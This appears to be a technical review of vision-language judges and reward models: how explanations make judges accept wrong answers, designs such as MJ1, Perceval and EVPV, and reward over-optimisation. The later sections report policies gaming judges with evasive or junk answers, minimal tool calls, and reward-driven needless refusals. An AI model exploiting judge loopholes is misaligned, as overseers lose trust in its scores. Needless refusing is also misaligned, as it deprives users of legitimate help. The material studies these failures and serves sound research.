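The theory supposes that a judge forms an impression of how good each answer is and accepts the answer if the impression clears a bar. Impressions of right answers follow one bell curve and impressions of wrong answers another, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the two curves, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion c is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the centres, and a lower c means a judge that accepts more readily. The formulas are

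d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, but 96% and 37% when the answers come with explanations.

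| Invented judge | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 90 | 20 | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 | −0.22 |
| With explanations | 96 | 37 | 1.75 + 0.33 = 2.08 | −0.71 |

The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as measured by d′, hardly changes, even though acceptance of wrong answers rises by 17 points and acceptance of right ones by only 6. The judge was already accepting nearly all the right answers, so a lower threshold could let in few more of them, while many wrong answers lay just below the old threshold. The lower threshold still reduces accuracy, from 85% to 79.5% if half the answers are right.

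In the real data, explanations lowered c by an average of 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, and c fell for 12 of the 14 judges. Average d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

Without explanations, these judges' average acceptance rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.5, so they had much less ability to lose than the invented judge. For plain justifications, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide relative to 0.5. The evidence for a lower bar is strong, but the judges' ability may also have risen or fallen moderately.

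This is hard to see in average accuracy, which fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Judges accepted more wrong answers, but they also accepted more right ones, which nearly offset the added errors. Gemma 3-27B even became more accurate while rejecting fewer wrong answers.

### What makes an explanation work

Judges evidently check whether an explanation fits the answer, rather than just reacting to the presence of extra text. Cai and colleagues also tested an empty explanation, which mentioned "key visual elements" without naming any, and it made judges slightly stricter. An explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter, and they rejected 74.5% of wrong answers and 54.0% of right ones. As in MM-JudgeBias, judges are good at detecting when two texts don't match.

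Persuasive language seems to have no added effect. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques introduced, and the ratings did not correlate with the drop in how often judges rejected wrong answers. Threats, which had the most rhetoric, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and a dense presentation of information, which had the least, lowered it by 14.4.

Judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was attached, compared with 10% for an empty one.

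Knowing the right answer only partly protects judges from accepting a wrong one. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves. They rejected about 84% of deliberately wrong answers when these came without an explanation, and 77% when they came with a persuasive one.

An annotation on the image can make judges even less likely to reject a wrong answer that comes with an explanation. The team tested 12 judges on questions about objects in photographs and drew a red box around the object each answer named, even when the answer was wrong. The judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with one, and 50.3% with both an explanation and a box. The box shows only that the named object exists, but judges seem to have treated it as evidence for the answer.

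The average drop was about 20 points for the eight open models and much smaller for most of the six commercial models. Two of the commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Luna didn't improve on the photograph questions, where explanations misled it too.

Reward models usually receive the answer and its reasoning as a single response. In that format, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the answer and explanation were separate.

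How much this matters depends on how the judge is used. A lower bar directly causes errors when a judge accepts or rejects answers one at a time, for example to filter training data. In a pairwise comparison, the effect of explanations cancels out unless only one answer has an explanation or one explanation is more convincing than the other. The judges in this study rated single answers, so its figures can't be applied directly to pairwise reward models.

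Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence additions to the judge's prompt. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers worked best, followed by telling it to work out its own answer first. Compared with giving the judge persuasive explanations and no added instruction, these raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13% in relative terms. But the conservative instruction added 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B and subtracted 1.0 for InternVL3.5-8B, so a developer would have to test it on each model.

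### Training a judge with altered answers

Most of the judges in these studies were general models prompted to judge. Only Perception-Judge, which Park and colleagues trained with GRPO, learned to judge through reinforcement learning. The experiments on informativeness and on explanations included no judge trained this way, and Cai and colleagues also set the commercial models' built-in reasoning to its lowest level. The four specialised judges in MM-JudgeBias, two versions each of LLaVA-Critic and Prometheus-Vision, were fine-tuned on written judgements.

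Its training data consist of about 3,000 sets of three responses. One response in each set is correct. A language model writes the second by changing a visual detail in the correct one while keeping the reasoning plausible, and writes a third with both a false detail and damaged reasoning. An automatic check discards cases where the change didn't take effect. Park and colleagues chose this method because models are better at inserting a subtle visual error on request than at spotting one.

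The judge has to rank the three responses in the order correct, false detail, false detail with bad reasoning. An output in the wrong format earns nothing. Otherwise the reward depends on how close the ranking is to the right one:

| Judge's ranking, best first | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, false detail, both faults | 1 |
| Correct, both faults, false detail | 2/3 |
| False detail, correct, both faults | 2/3 |
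| False detail, both faults, correct | 1/3 |
| Both faults, correct, false detail | 1/3 |
| Both faults, false detail, correct | 0 |

Park and colleagues derive these values from a measure of distance between sequences and present the method as an alternative to pairwise labels. But the reward is exactly the share of the three possible pairs that the judge orders correctly, so it is still pairwise supervision, with all three comparisons made at once.

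The reward penalizes two quite different mistakes equally. A judge loses a third of the reward if it prefers six cars to four, or if it puts the correct answer first but swaps the two wrong ones. A judge that ignored the image and ranked only by the quality of the reasoning would put the response with both faults last, guess between the other two, and earn 5/6 of the reward on average.

GRPO compensates for this by standardising rewards within each group. Suppose all five outputs for a question rank the response with both faults last, and three of them rank the correct response first. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1, 2/3 and 2/3, which give advantages of +0.82 and −1.22, the same as rewards of 1 and 0 would give. Once the judge has learned to recognise bad reasoning, the update therefore depends entirely on whether it detects the false detail.

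Perception-Judge was more accurate on the altered pairs than the model it started from (85.7% versus 76.6%), and it made fewer errors of both kinds. Errors on questions the judge could answer itself fell by almost half, from 14.1% to 7.6%.

The improvement on ordinary pairs was much smaller. Agreement with human preferences on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, excluding ties, rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. One reason may be that few ordinary pairs differ by just one visual detail. Another may be that the altered test pairs resemble the training data. A judge can learn to recognise the wording of machine-made edits, as the text-only models trained on POVID did.

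For single scores, Park and colleagues report that the judge's average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.404 to 0.466 after training, above GPT-4o's 0.439. But the plain average of the 14 task results is 0.30 before training and 0.35 after, while GPT-4o's plain average matches its reported 0.439. On plain averages, the trained judge improved but is still well behind GPT-4o.

An ablation with 10,000 training examples per version suggests that the altered answers contributed little to this correlation. Reinforcement learning on ordinary preference pairs raised it from 0.404 to 0.454, about 70% of the total gain. Switching to altered answers raised it to 0.458, and adding the ranking reward raised it to 0.476. The ablation measured agreement with human judgements but not accuracy on the altered pairs, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning on ordinary preferences would also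 make a judge less likely to follow a false response.

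## Judges that check visual claims one by one

Perception-Judge was trained with a reward for ranking answers correctly, which did not require it to identify the false visual detail. BIRCH did correct individual details, but only through prompting. Several other designs add an explicit step in which a model lists an answer's claims about the image and checks each one against the image.

An invented chart question shows what such a check has to catch. A bar chart shows that a shop sold 40 bicycles in 2022 and 50 in 2023, and the question asks by what percentage sales grew. A vision-language model answers in four steps:

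1. The 2022 bar reaches 40.
2. The 2023 bar reaches 60.
3. Sales rose by 60 − 40 = 20.
4. 20/40 = 50%, so sales grew by 50%.

Only step 2 is wrong. Steps 3 and 4 follow from it correctly, but they lead to a wrong answer. The right answer is 25%. A consistency check like R1-Reward's would pass this solution because the conclusion fits the reasoning.

*Grounding the Score* includes a real case of the same kind. The question is where a function is continuous but not differentiable. Its graph has a sharp corner at x = 1, but the solution puts the corner at x = −2, bases its conclusion on that, and then "verifies" x = −2 in a final step.

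### One item through MJ1's chain

MJ1, a judge that Haize Labs published in March 2026, compares two responses in five written stages. Suppose that Answer A is the solution above and that Answer B reads both bars correctly and gets 25%. If all goes well, the judge proceeds like this:

1. Observations: it describes the image, with one bar at 40 and the other at 50.
2. Claims: it lists what each answer says about the image. A says 40 and 60, and B says 40 and 50.
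3. Verification: it compares each claim with its own observations. A's 60 fails and the other three pass.
4. Evaluation: it compares the answers on a fixed list of criteria.
5. Scoring: it gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, with no ties allowed, say 3 for A and 9 for B.

The judge writes its observations before any other text to counter visual forgetting. But its input already contains both answers, so A's "60" can still influence what it reports seeing. The informativeness bias can also affect the evaluation stage. The seven criteria for visual reasoning include clarity, depth and helpfulness, so a judge could mark the 60 as false and still prefer A for its fuller explanation.

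### A reward for verdicts that survive a swap

Early in training, MJ1 chose the first response about twice as often as the second, although the labels were balanced. Its developers addressed this with a counterfactual consistency reward. After the judge finishes, the training code swaps the two responses in the input, swaps the labels A and B throughout the first three stages of the judge's output, and deletes the last two stages, the evaluation and the scores. The judge then writes those two stages again, and earns 1 point if it still prefers the same response under its new label.

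The total reward adds this to 1 point for a correct verdict and up to 0.2 for the right format. For the chart question, where B is correct, that gives:

| Verdict before and after the swap | Reward |
|---|---|
| Prefers B both times | 2.2 |
| Prefers B, then A | 1.2 |
| Prefers A both times | 1.2 |
| Prefers A, then B | 0.2 |

A wrong verdict that stays the same after the swap therefore gets the same reward as a right verdict that changes. R1-Reward avoids this problem by giving its consistency reward only when the verdict is right.

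*MJ1* argues that the reward also encourages the judge to use the image, because verdicts based on invented observations would be arbitrary and wouldn't follow the swap. But the swap keeps the observations and the verification, so a wrong observation can still produce consistent verdicts. If the judge misread the second bar as 60 and accepted A's claim, it starts the rewritten stages from the same misreading and should pick A again. The paper concedes that a judge could in principle be consistent without using the image, but says this would be difficult.

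They also tested the untrained base model with real, shuffled and blank images. Consistency was highest with real images and lowest with shuffled ones, and accuracy fell close to chance without the real images. This is weaker support than it looks, because some test pairs came from image editing, where the responses are themselves images and any judge would have to guess if they were blank.

### What the chain adds and what the training adds

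MJ1's base model is Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. The developers first tried the chain as a prompt, without any training, on 500 pairs from each of two tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The lower half of the table covers all 1,000 pairs in each task, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the upper half.

| Version | Image editing (%) | Visual reasoning (%) |
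|---|---|---|
| Untrained, open-ended reasoning, 500 pairs | 62.4 | 53.4 |
| Untrained, MJ1's chain, 500 pairs | 66.2 | 55.1 |
| Base model, all pairs | 59.5 | 57.3 |
| Trained MJ1, all pairs | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The chain alone added 3.8 points on image editing (19 pairs) and 1.7 points on reasoning (eight or nine pairs). The reasoning gain could easily be due to chance.

The trained judge scores 77.0% over all four tasks in the benchmark, up from 58.5% for the base model. Most of that 18.5-point gain must come from training, first by imitating written judgements and then by GRPO, on about 70,000 pairs in total. But the developers didn't train a judge without the chain, or one without the consistency reward, so nobody knows how well ordinary reasoning would have done with the same data. The chain may also matter more after training than before it.

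MJ1's narrow lead over Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 76.3%, comes from judging generated and edited images. On visual reasoning, the task closest to judging answers about images, Gemini led 79.5% to 76.4%.

### Penalising the false phrase

MJ1 checks claims separately but still ends with one score per answer. A process reward model scores the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents one called Perceval that looks only for errors of perception. It checks a response's claims about the image and returns the exact phrases it finds false. For the chart question, it should return "The 2023 bar reaches 60" and ignore the arithmetic.

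To train the judge, the team had Qwen2.5-VL answer questions, most of which required finding a small object in a large image. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the false claims in the answers, and another copy of Qwen2.5-VL learned to reproduce these marks.

Perceval's main use is in training a policy with GRPO. Instead of the output's shared advantage A, each token gets

A′ = A − α × m × |A|,

where m is 1 inside a flagged phrase and 0 elsewhere, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The team uses α = 0.1. If a right answer has an advantage of +0.58, a false phrase in it gets +0.52. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1.73, the false phrase gets −1.90.

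This correction is mild, because training still reinforces a false phrase in a right answer, only 10% less than the words around it. The correction also disappears whenever all the outputs in a group earn the same reward. In the chart example, the final answer is wrong, so plain GRPO already discourages the whole solution. Perceval discourages step 2 slightly more, but it still discourages the valid arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 as much as plain GRPO does.

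A stronger penalty did harm. The table shows results for a policy with 3 billion parameters, where α = 0 is plain GRPO.

| α | V* (%) | RealWorldQA (%) | MathVision (%) | ChartQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 62.2 | 23.4 | 83.3 |
| 0.03 | 81.7 | 63.1 | 22.7 | 84.4 |
| 0.1 | 83.3 | 64.9 | 26.3 | 85.0 |
| 0.3 | 78.5 | 61.8 | 22.0 | 84.6 |

Min and colleagues think a large penalty hurts performance because it also discourages harmless words inside flagged phrases. Phrases that Perceval flags by mistake would have the same effect, but the team reports no error rate for Perceval. The team also compared values of α on the same benchmarks it used to report its results, so the chosen value probably looks better than it is. V* has only 191 questions, so the rise from 80.1% to 83.3% means six more correct answers.

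Across the eight benchmarks in the main comparison, GRPO alone raised the smaller policy's average from 53.9% to 58.2%, and adding Perceval raised it to 59.8%. For the policy with 7 billion parameters, the average rose from 57.3% to 62.6% with GRPO alone and to 63.7% with Perceval added. Perceval added 1.7 and 1.1 points, much less than GRPO did. Some of the gains were in mathematics, even though the team used Perceval only on training questions about perception.

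Perceval seems more useful after training, when the policy is answering questions. The system cuts a response just before the first flagged phrase and has the policy continue from there. In the chart example, the policy would keep step 1 and rewrite steps 2 to 4, so one correct flag could repair the whole solution. With up to four attempts, the smaller policy's score on V* rose from 83.3% to 88.0%, compared with 85.3% for a majority vote over four answers. With up to 16 attempts, it reached 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote over 16. Adding a note about what was wrong before the policy continued didn't help further.

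### Extracting the evidence once

Perceval has to inspect the image again for every response. Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), the method in *Grounding the Score*, extracts the evidence once and reuses it for every step of every candidate solution:

1. The policy writes, beside each step, the visual fact that the step relies on, or "null" if there is none.
2. An extractor, which receives the image and the question but no solution, lists the facts it finds, with a confidence for each. They can be numbers, relations such as "parallel", or descriptions of how parts fit together.
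3. A program compares the policy's premises with these facts. A number within 15% of the extracted value gets that fact's confidence as its score, and a number with no match gets 0. A premise that the program can't interpret gets 0.5.
4. The geometric mean of the scores is the solution's reliability, r.
5. A separate step judge gives each step a reward between −1 and 1. If the step has a visual premise, the program multiplies its reward by σ(10(r − 0.5)), which is close to 1 when r is high and close to 0 when r is low.

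For the chart, suppose the extractor finds 40 and 50, each with a confidence of 0.9. The first premise scores 0.9. The second scores 0, because 60 and 50 differ by 10/60, or 17%. The geometric mean is then almost zero (the formula adds a millionth to each score to keep it above zero), and the multiplier is 0.007.

If the step judge gave every step 0.8, the rewards for steps 1 and 2 would drop to about 0.005. Steps 3 and 4 have no visual premise, so they would keep their 0.8. The overall score is the geometric mean of (reward + 1)/2 over the steps, which would be 0.67. A correct solution whose steps all kept 0.8 would score 0.90, so the method would pick the right answer even though the step judge missed the error.

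The example also shows some weaknesses. Step 1 is right but loses its reward because r covers the whole solution. The 15% tolerance is generous for a chart. If the policy had read the second bar as 55, the premise would pass, and the answer would be 37.5% instead of 25%. The multiplier also weakens penalties as much as rewards. If the step judge had recognised step 2 as false and given it −0.8, multiplying by 0.007 would remove nearly all of the penalty and raise the solution's score.

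### What the extracted facts contribute

On VisualProcessBench, where every step of a solution has a label, the developers' own step judge reached a macro-F1 of 67.5%, compared with 62.0% for VisualPRM, an earlier process reward model. Macro-F1 gives the detection of right steps and of wrong steps equal weight. Changing the evidence had these effects:

| Evidence | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Structured facts | 67.5 |
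| A caption instead | 63.4 |
| None | 62.1 |
| Shuffled facts | 59.8 |

Garbled facts lowered the score more than having no facts. In another test, the developers dropped some of the facts and the score fell to 35.8%. They attribute this to incomplete evidence, but that is hard to reconcile with the fact that removing all the facts lowered the score much less.

EVPV also works with general models as step judges, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 67.1% to 68.6% and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 58.5% to 65.5%. These judges received the extracted facts as text. The gain must come from those facts, because a judge's reward is positive for a right step and negative for a wrong one, and EVPV's positive multiplier cannot change that sign. However, the macro-F1 of the developers' own judge varied slightly (from 66.7% to 67.5%) when they changed the 0.5 in the multiplier, so their evaluation must differ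 somewhere from the published description.

The multiplier can matter when the system chooses among several solutions, because the choice then depends on the size of each reward. The table gives plain averages over six benchmarks for InternVL2.5 policies of three sizes.

| Policy | One answer (%) | Best of 8, VisualPRM (%) | Best of 8, EVPV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 36.7 | 45.1 | 46.4 |
| 26B | 41.1 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
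| 38B | 48.5 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

Even here, most of the improvement comes from the step judge. Choosing the solution with the largest share of positive rewards, which the multiplier can't affect, lowered the averages by only 0.7 to 1.0 points. On MathVerse-VO, where the whole problem is inside the image, VisualPRM's choices scored more than 6 points higher for each of the two smaller policies, even though one would expect a method that checks visual premises to do best on those problems.

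### Comparing two pictures instead of words and a picture

Checking is easier when the output can be rendered as an image. In vision-to-code tasks, a model converts an image of a chart, table or drawing into code, and running the code draws the image again. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to compare the new image with the original and list the differences, with a location and a severity for each. If the policy in the chart example had to reproduce the chart, it would draw the second bar at 60 instead of 50, and the judge would only have to detect the difference in height. Visual-ERM can't check the answer to the percentage question, because "50%" doesn't produce a chart to compare with the original.

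The reward is

1 if the code runs + (1 − total severity / highest total severity in the batch).

If three charts have total severities of 2, 4 and 8, they earn 1.75, 1.5 and 1.0.

Simpler automatic rewards miss many errors. One compares the written table with the correct text, and gave 0.92 out of 1 to a table with wrong numbers and a wrong header. Another measures how similar two images look to DINO, a general-purpose image encoder. It gave over 0.99 to a chart with mistakes in its colour bar, its bubble positions and its vertical axis. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with each reward:

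| Reward used in training | Charts | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 76.8 |
| Text comparison | | 74.8 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 |

As a reward, DINO similarity produced most of the improvement on charts, but it made the policy much worse on tables, where small differences in text matter more. Only Visual-ERM helped on tables.

The list of differences is also useful without further training. When the original policy reviewed and revised its own chart code, its score fell from 69.6 to 65.7. With three rounds of feedback from Visual-ERM, it rose to 77.6, almost as high as after reinforcement learning. A separate checker can evidently find errors that the policy misses when it reviews its own code.

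### Cropping, zooming and fetching pages

A judge that can't make out a detail might do better with a closer view. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained ARM-Thinker, a judge that can crop and zoom into an image, fetch pages from a long document, and run 19 checks on text, such as counting words. In their example, the judge must choose between two answers, 89104 and 89706, to a question about the zip code for mailing a complaint form. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, settles on a Las Vegas address and picks 89104. ARM-Thinker searches the document, finds the mailing address in Carson City on page 5, and correctly picks 89706.

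ARM-Thinker's average accuracy was 16.2% higher than its base model's on reward-model benchmarks, and 9.6% higher on tasks that need tools or close inspection of an image. It also trained on many new preference pairs, so these figures don't isolate the tools' contribution.

Training uses GRPO in two stages. The first rewards the judge for using the correct format and for calling a tool at all. The second adds a bonus to the reward for a correct verdict if at least one tool call succeeded. Ding and colleagues describe this bonus as credit for tools that contribute to the verdict, but the formula doesn't measure whether they contributed. For the bicycle chart, a judge could crop an empty corner, guess correctly, and still get the bonus.

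*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar problem in early experiments with tools. Models made only one tool call, whatever the task needed, because that was enough to earn the rewards for accuracy and good reasoning. The developers added a reward for matching an expert's estimate of how many calls a task required.

The available comparisons don't show a clear advantage for tools. On V*, Perceval's larger policy scored 86.4% without tools, while DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models of the same size that can manipulate the image, scored 87.4% and 84.3%. On VisualProcessBench, the tool-using process reward model TIM-PRM scored 61.7%, below EVPV's 67.5%. These systems also differ in their training data, so the scores are weak evidence about tools in general. Tools also require more computation. TIM-PRM calls one in about 21% of steps, so eight solutions of ten steps each would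 need around 17 calls, while EVPV's extractor runs once.

### When the checker misreads the chart

In nearly all these designs, the checker is a vision-language model. If it also reads the second bar as 60, MJ1 will pass A's claim and reject B's, and Perceval will flag the true statement in a correct solution. EVPV will reverse its ranking, because 50 is then too far from the extracted value. A person can see such a mistake in the written check, but writing out the check doesn't prevent it. The risk is greater when the checker and the policy are closely related, as Perceval and its policies are, because they may misread the same things.

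EVPV has the most detailed error rates. Human annotators compared its extracted facts with the images for 534 questions.

| Type of fact | Extracted facts that were right (%) | Needed facts that it found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 83.2 | 90.4 |
| Relations | 73.8 | 88.3 |
| Structure | 88.7 | 94.9 |
| All | 82.2 | 91.5 |

Each image came with 1.3 false facts on average. The original sample had 600 questions, but the developers left out 66 because the output was missing or invalid, so the real failure rate is higher.

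Because the reliability score is a geometric mean, a single missing fact can lower it sharply. If a correct solution relies on four numbers and the extractor finds each with a probability of 90.4%, independently of the others, it finds all four only 67% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, at least one true premise scores 0 and every visual step loses almost all its reward. When the system ranks several solutions to the same question, a missing fact affects all those that rely on it, which limits the harm. A misread value is worse because it can make the system favour the wrong solution.

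EVPV also depends on the policy to declare its premises. Human-verified annotations of 415 solutions showed that policies wrote "null" instead of a premise for 5.9% of the steps that needed the image. The rate was 10.6% for the smallest policy and 1.2% for the largest. The developers didn't train these policies to raise the EVPV score, so training didn't reward them for leaving out premises. Training a policy to raise the score could reward it for writing "null" beside a doubtful reading, because EVPV would then not check that reading.

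Visual-ERM makes many mistakes even though it has the easier task. On its developers' benchmark of 1,335 image pairs, it scored 42.1% on a strict F1 measure, which penalises both missed differences and invented ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.6%, and Visual-ERM's base model scored 5.3%. The comparison may favour Visual-ERM because GPT-5 mini annotated its training data and was one of three models that drafted the benchmark's labels, which experts then revised. Visual-ERM's success as a training reward suggests that a checker can be useful for training even if it misses many differences, as long as its total scores tend to rank outputs correctly.

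Another way to reduce the risk is to have people verify the visual facts in advance. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Johns Hopkins, StepFun and Tsinghua, did this for 1,038 detailed images. Three leading models wrote and revised descriptions of each image until they agreed on one, which a person then checked. Gemini 3 Pro turned these descriptions into 10,718 checklist items, which people refined. To grade a model's description of an image, a language model marks each checklist item as satisfied or not. This grader works only with text, so it can't misread the image, though it can still misunderstand the description.

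The checklist has essential items, which cover the main facts, and other items, which cover details that models often get wrong. A description that fails any essential item scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the other items it satisfies. For the bicycle chart, "the 2023 bar reaches 50" would be a natural essential item, so a description that said 60 would score zero however good the rest was.

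Wei and colleagues report that models often satisfy individual items but fail the whole set, which they call a reliability gap. Sina's *霍普金斯大学与StepFun联手，打造能真正"看懂"图片的AI评估标准* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives figures for the highest-scoring model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite. It satisfied 95.59% of essential items, but all of them for only 82.85% of images. Independent errors would produce most of that gap, since images have an average of 3.9 essential items and 0.9559^3.9 is about 84%.

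Like the captions that Sun and colleagues gave their reward model, verified descriptions are practical for a fixed test set but hard to produce for the large, changing image collections used in training. The team also discarded every image on which the three models did not agree, which probably removed many images that a model acting as checker would misread.

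## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect visual reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy can raise its score by answering better or by finding answers that the reward model wrongly accepts. The second leads to over-optimisation, in which the score rises but true quality doesn't.

### Why accuracy on ordinary answers isn't enough

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two vision-language models, describes early training runs in which the policy, after more than 500 iterations, began to answer counting questions with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Some judge models accepted this answer.

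Suppose a policy gives this evasive answer to 10 of 1,000 counting questions, and the judge wrongly accepts it nine times. On the other 990 answers, the judge is wrong 2% of the time, or about 20 times. It makes 29 errors, so its accuracy is 97.1%. Now suppose training raises the number of evasive answers to 800 while the judge stays the same. The judge makes 720 errors on those and 4 on the rest, and its accuracy drops to 27.6%.

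GRPO can cause such a shift quickly when the questions are hard. If seven of eight outputs are honest but wrong, the evasive eighth may be the only one rewarded, which gives it an advantage of +2.65. On an easy question, where six honest outputs are also rewarded, its advantage is only +0.38.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this account on text-only mathematics problems. They define the exposure of a flaw as

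exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of them that have the flaw, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts such a response. With 256 responses per step, the evasive answer above has an exposure of 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3, so it earns a reward about twice per step.

One study put up to 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone "{", into a small policy's fine-tuning data and then trained the policy with GRPO against seven judges. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, all on hard problems. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six.

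The judges' ordinary accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit them. Of two related judges, one was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers and the other 93.3%. But the more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

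Without the planted examples, this policy almost never wrote such answers, and it did not exploit the judge in 300 steps. With longer training, a policy can learn to do so without planted examples. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reward from the same 97.9% judge diverged from GPT-4o's assessment after about 450 iterations, mostly because the judge rewarded single symbols and gibberish. Judges of answers about images can be exploited more subtly, since a plausible explanation is often enough to make them accept a wrong answer.

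A weak verifier can also harm performance on tasks it doesn't score. The GLM developers trained one model on many kinds of task at once, with a carefully built verifier for science and mathematics and a poor one for questions about several images. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped rising, and scores on related benchmarks fell sharply.

### Measuring the gap with a gold reward model

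Tracking true quality during training would take many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label pairs of text answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and measured the results with the gold model.

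They describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the effect is easy to work out. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

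| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With this proxy, picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking the best of eight. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

The proxy must err systematically on high-scoring answers for the gold score to fall, because random errors alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, with both normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

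Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It found that these methods also overoptimize, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

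Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement. Data helps slowly, too. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

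### Three rewards for answers about images

All of that work used text. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made similar comparisons for vision-language models. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, mainly on safety questions, where the model should answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. Each model went through ordinary fine-tuning and then GRPO with one of three rewards.

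The outcome-only reward depends mainly on the question's risk label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot":

| Question | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A policy that can't distinguish risky questions from harmless ones earns a higher expected reward by refusing whenever the estimated chance of risk is above one in three. In the training set without ambiguous questions, 64% of the questions are harmless, but refusing all of them would still earn an average reward of 0.12, compared with −0.12 for answering all of them.

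This reward also does not depend on an answer's content. It subtracts 0.01 for each word and adds 0.1 if the answer has more than five words. A helpful 100-word answer to a harmless question therefore scores 0.60, while an irrelevant six-word answer scores 1.54.

The answer-aware reward gives refusing and answering less weight and adds a term for overlap with a reference answer:

3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response).

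If the reference is "The train has four cars", the response "The train has six cars" contains four of the reference's five words and scores 2.68 on this term, compared with 3.0 for a full match. So this reward strongly discourages irrelevant answers but penalises a false detail only slightly.

The evidence-aware reward adds up to 0.75 for mentioning things from a list of what the image shows, and subtracts up to 1.6 for words that are in neither the list nor the reference. A program checks only for matching words, so a response can get the bonus by naming listed objects, even if it describes them incorrectly.

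### Hacking rates from invented counts

To measure quality, Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B as the oracle. It classifies each response as reward hacking or not, based on the image, question, risk label and reference. The prompt's definition of hacking includes needless refusals, generic answers and safe but unhelpful responses.

The reward hacking rate is the share of all the trained policy's responses that the oracle labels as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among responses that earn more reward than the fine-tuned model's response did before reinforcement learning. Suppose a test has 200 questions:

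| | All responses | Reward rose | Reward did not rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Labelled as hacking | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Share | 30% | 45% | 20% |

The reward hacking rate is 30% (60/200) and the newly rewarded failure rate is 45% (36/80), so hacking is more common where the reward went up.

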